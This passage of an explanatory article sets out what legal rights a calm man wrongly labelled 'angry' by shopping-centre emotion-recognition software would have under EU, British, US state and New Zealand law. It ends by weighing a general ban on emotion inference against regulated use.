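If the centre holds personal data about the man, he can ask for a copy. He would need to ask quickly, before it deletes the record, and might have to give the time, the place and a photograph of himself. The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to keep identifying information just to answer such requests. If the centre can show that it can't tell which record is his, his rights to a copy and a correction don't apply unless he provides enough information to find it.

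If he gets the record and finds the entry "angry, 82%", the centre could argue that the entry is accurate because the software did produce that output. The man could reply that he wasn't angry.

In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's written comments were the candidate's personal data, although they were opinions. It also held that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which they were collected. The guard wanted to know whether the man was angry, and he was calm, so the label "angry, 82%" was wrong for that purpose. It would still be an accurate record for a researcher who wanted to know what the software produced.

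The man has a good argument on this reasoning, but no court has clearly settled whether it applies to emotion readouts. He would also find it difficult to prove his point, because the centre has only his word and a few seconds of video. The GDPR lets him add a statement to an incomplete record. He can also require the centre to restrict most uses of a disputed label while it checks the label, which could stop the centre from acting on it for a time.

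### Objecting to the readout or contesting a decision

If the centre relies on a legitimate interest to read the man's face, he can object on grounds relating to his own situation, for example that his resting face looks angry and guards keep stopping him. The centre must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. If it uses his data for direct marketing, he has an absolute right to object, although it is debatable whether an advertisement on a public screen counts as direct marketing.

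A camera that reads everyone's face can't leave out a man who objects unless it recognises him. The centre would have to switch the system off, offer a route without cameras, or store his face so that the system could ignore it. The last option would still involve analysing his face, which is what he objected to.

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions, often described as a right to contest them, applies only when a decision relies solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Switching a screen from a beer advertisement to one for holidays would rarely meet this test, but automatically barring the man from the shopping centre for a month might.

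The guard's role makes the man's case less certain. The decision isn't solely automated if the guard looks at the picture, watches the man for a while and makes up his own mind, but it may be if he removes everyone the system flags. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

For passers-by, this rule would work more as a ban than as a right to contest. The GDPR allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Someone walking through a shopping centre has probably signed no contract and given no consent, so the centre would need a law authorising the decision.

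The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether the man could rely on this right in December 2026.

### Complaints, fines and compensation

If there was no sign, the man can complain to the authority that enforces the AI Act in his country. According to the European Commission, any other person or organisation with grounds to think an operator has broken the rules can also complain. The authorities can act without a complaint too. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, it is the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €500,000 could pay at most €15,000.

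None of this money goes to the man. To get compensation, he would have to sue under the GDPR, which covers damage including distress. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious. Being led out of a shopping centre in front of other people would give him a better claim than a label he learned about months later. He can also complain to a data protection authority, or ask a qualifying non-profit to complain for him.

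### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban or its specific duty to inform people about emotion recognition. The man would have to rely mainly on the British version of the GDPR, which gives him similar rights to information, access, correction and objection.

In October 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, warned organisations that emotion analysis technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and said it had not yet seen one that met data protection requirements. The warning did not ban the technology, so a shop that wants to use it can still try to show that its system complies.

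The regulator's 2024 biometric guidance mainly covers systems that recognise who people are, and has much less on systems that infer what they feel. Its AI guidance is more useful for correcting a label. There, the regulator advises organisations to make clear in their records that AI inferences about people are statistical guesses, not facts. If the centre recorded "software estimate: angry", the man would find it harder to call the record inaccurate, but the guard would have less reason to treat the label as true.

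Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets organisations make significant automated decisions in more circumstances than before, if they don't use specially protected data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The right to contest therefore matters more in Britain than in the EU, where many of the same decisions would be unlawful. This right doesn't apply when a human is meaningfully involved in making the decision.

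JUSTICE wants the government to tighten the rules on police biometrics, but those rules alone would not control what an advertiser does in a shopping centre.

### The United States

In the United States, the man's rights depend mainly on which state he is in. Illinois has had one of the strictest biometric laws since 2008. A private company must give people written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of their "face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any further harm. Since a 2024 amendment, if a company scans the same person repeatedly in the same way, that person can recover damages only once.

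If Illinois's biometric privacy law covers emotion readouts, it comes close to banning them in shops and streets, because no company can collect signed consent forms from everyone who walks past. The software measures faces, for instance by placing landmarks around the eyes and mouth, but companies argue that the law covers only scans that can identify someone. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California accepted that argument in a case against Meta about photographs of people who didn't use Facebook. Its interpretation doesn't bind the Illinois courts, which could still decide differently. The law doesn't apply to state or local government agencies, so many stations would be exempt.

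California passed a narrower law, AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional states or to collect data from their nervous systems. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, and Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* also gives a January start, so the ban isn't in force in December 2026.

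The law has exceptions for safety and for some aircraft and defence work. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, so the total could be large if courts count every employee or every use separately. Some descriptions of the law are out of date. GovBuddy's summary still includes limits on facial recognition that aren't in the signed text. It also mentions an employee's right to sue, but the legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that legislators removed this from the bill's official summary. The signed text still mentions employees recovering a penalty, but it expressly gives enforcement power only to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

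Workers have reason to want such a law. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. AB 1883 may not cover empathy scores, since an employer could say they measure how well someone treats patients rather than what the worker feels.

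A California shop that points one camera at the cashier and another at the customer may soon have to switch off only the first, because the new requirement would not protect customers. The customer may have rights under the state's general privacy law, which covers larger businesses and some inferences about people, but these rights also depend on whether the business can link the information to the customer.

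### New Zealand's default ban

New Zealand has a clearer rule for public places. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) bars organisations from using biometric information to infer people's emotions, moods or intentions unless an exception applies. The code took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems and on 3 August 2026 for existing ones. Biometric information here doesn't have to identify people by their bodies, but it must still be personal information.

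An organisation may infer emotions if it reasonably believes this is necessary to help someone with accessibility, or to prevent or lessen a serious threat to life, health or public safety. It may also do so for research or statistics if it has ethical approval and publishes nothing that could identify people. A separate exception covers health information that the person has expressly authorised someone to infer.

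The code deals with engagement more clearly than the AI Act does. Organisations may infer fatigue, alertness or attention only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to reduce a risk to health or safety, or if one of the general exceptions applies. A lorry company could infer fatigue to keep drivers awake, but a shop couldn't infer attention to see whether customers liked an advertisement. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, gave the example of a business trying to sense whether people become more excited as they pass a product. Biometric Update's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code for New Zealand comes into effect* describes this practice as "more or less prohibited" under the code.

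In New Zealand, the shopping centre would probably have to show that reading the man's emotions was necessary to deal with a serious threat. A general wish to spot angry visitors doesn't seem enough. Even if an exception applied, the centre would normally have to tell people clearly, before or when it collected their information, why it was collecting it and whether there was an alternative.

The correction rule is also more practical than most. If an organisation refuses to correct biometric information, the person can supply a statement, and the organisation must take reasonable steps to attach it so that anyone who reads the information will also read the statement. It must also tell others who have received the information, as far as is reasonably practicable. (The code's examples of biometric information are recordings and templates, not results such as "angry", so the man might have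 to use the similar correction right in the general Privacy Act for the label itself.)

The code still leaves gaps. Like the AI Act, it doesn't cover the detection of readily apparent expressions, so a shop could count smiles. Its limit on inferring emotions doesn't apply to intelligence agencies. An organisation that collects information only for statistics, and publishes nothing that could identify anyone, may not have to tell people about the collection, although it would need ethical approval to infer their emotions.

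### A general ban or regulated use

The final AI Act bans inferring people's emotions only in workplaces and education, but some European institutions wanted a broader ban. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban with exceptions only for certain uses, such as health and research. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to include policing and border control in the ban.

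The European Commission explains this limit by the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. But the Act's preamble also contains scientific objections to the technology, citing its limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These problems also apply when the person on camera is a customer. The man also has little power over a security guard, and even less over a police officer. These are good reasons to extend the ban to any use in which a readout could get someone stopped, questioned or removed.

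Other arguments for a ban don't depend on accuracy. Emine Akar, in IFOW's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025), proposes a right to "emotional privacy", which includes the freedom to remain emotionally opaque. On this view, labeling a person's emotions is an intrusion even if the label is correct and the operator has posted a sign at the entrance.

Supporters of regulated use can point out that a general ban would treat very different uses alike. Comparing how two large crowds react to two advertisements exposes no individual, and it can work even when individual readouts are unreliable. A ban without exceptions would also prevent uses in accessibility and medical care, and make it harder to test whether the technology works in real shops and stations. It might not stop the most doubtful uses, because a vendor could remove the word "angry" and sell the same security guards a detector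 of lowered brows.

New Zealand's approach answers most of these objections. It allows exceptions for accessibility, serious threats and research, but an organisation must justify using one. It would rule out some harmless advertising tests, which seems a small loss. The problem of relabelling remains, but regulators could reduce it by checking how operators use an expression detector as well as what its screen displays.

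A default ban also has a practical advantage over individual rights, because it doesn't depend on people knowing that a system read their expressions. Access, correction, objection and contesting a decision normally start with a request from the person concerned, and the man has no reason to make one if there was no sign and the guard said only "please leave". The European Commission acknowledges, on the page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, that people are increasingly exposed to emotion recognition without their knowledge. In the public deployments that researchers and journalists have documented, people mostly learned of the readouts from publicity or a records request.

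A ban applies whether or not the man knows about the camera, but someone has to discover the camera before regulators can enforce the ban. Regulators can inspect shops and ask vendors for their customer lists, and employees can report what they see on the guards' screens. The law could also require the guard to tell the man that software had flagged him. The AI Act includes a similar duty for organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people, who must be told so. The EU has postponed this duty, among others, to December 2027.
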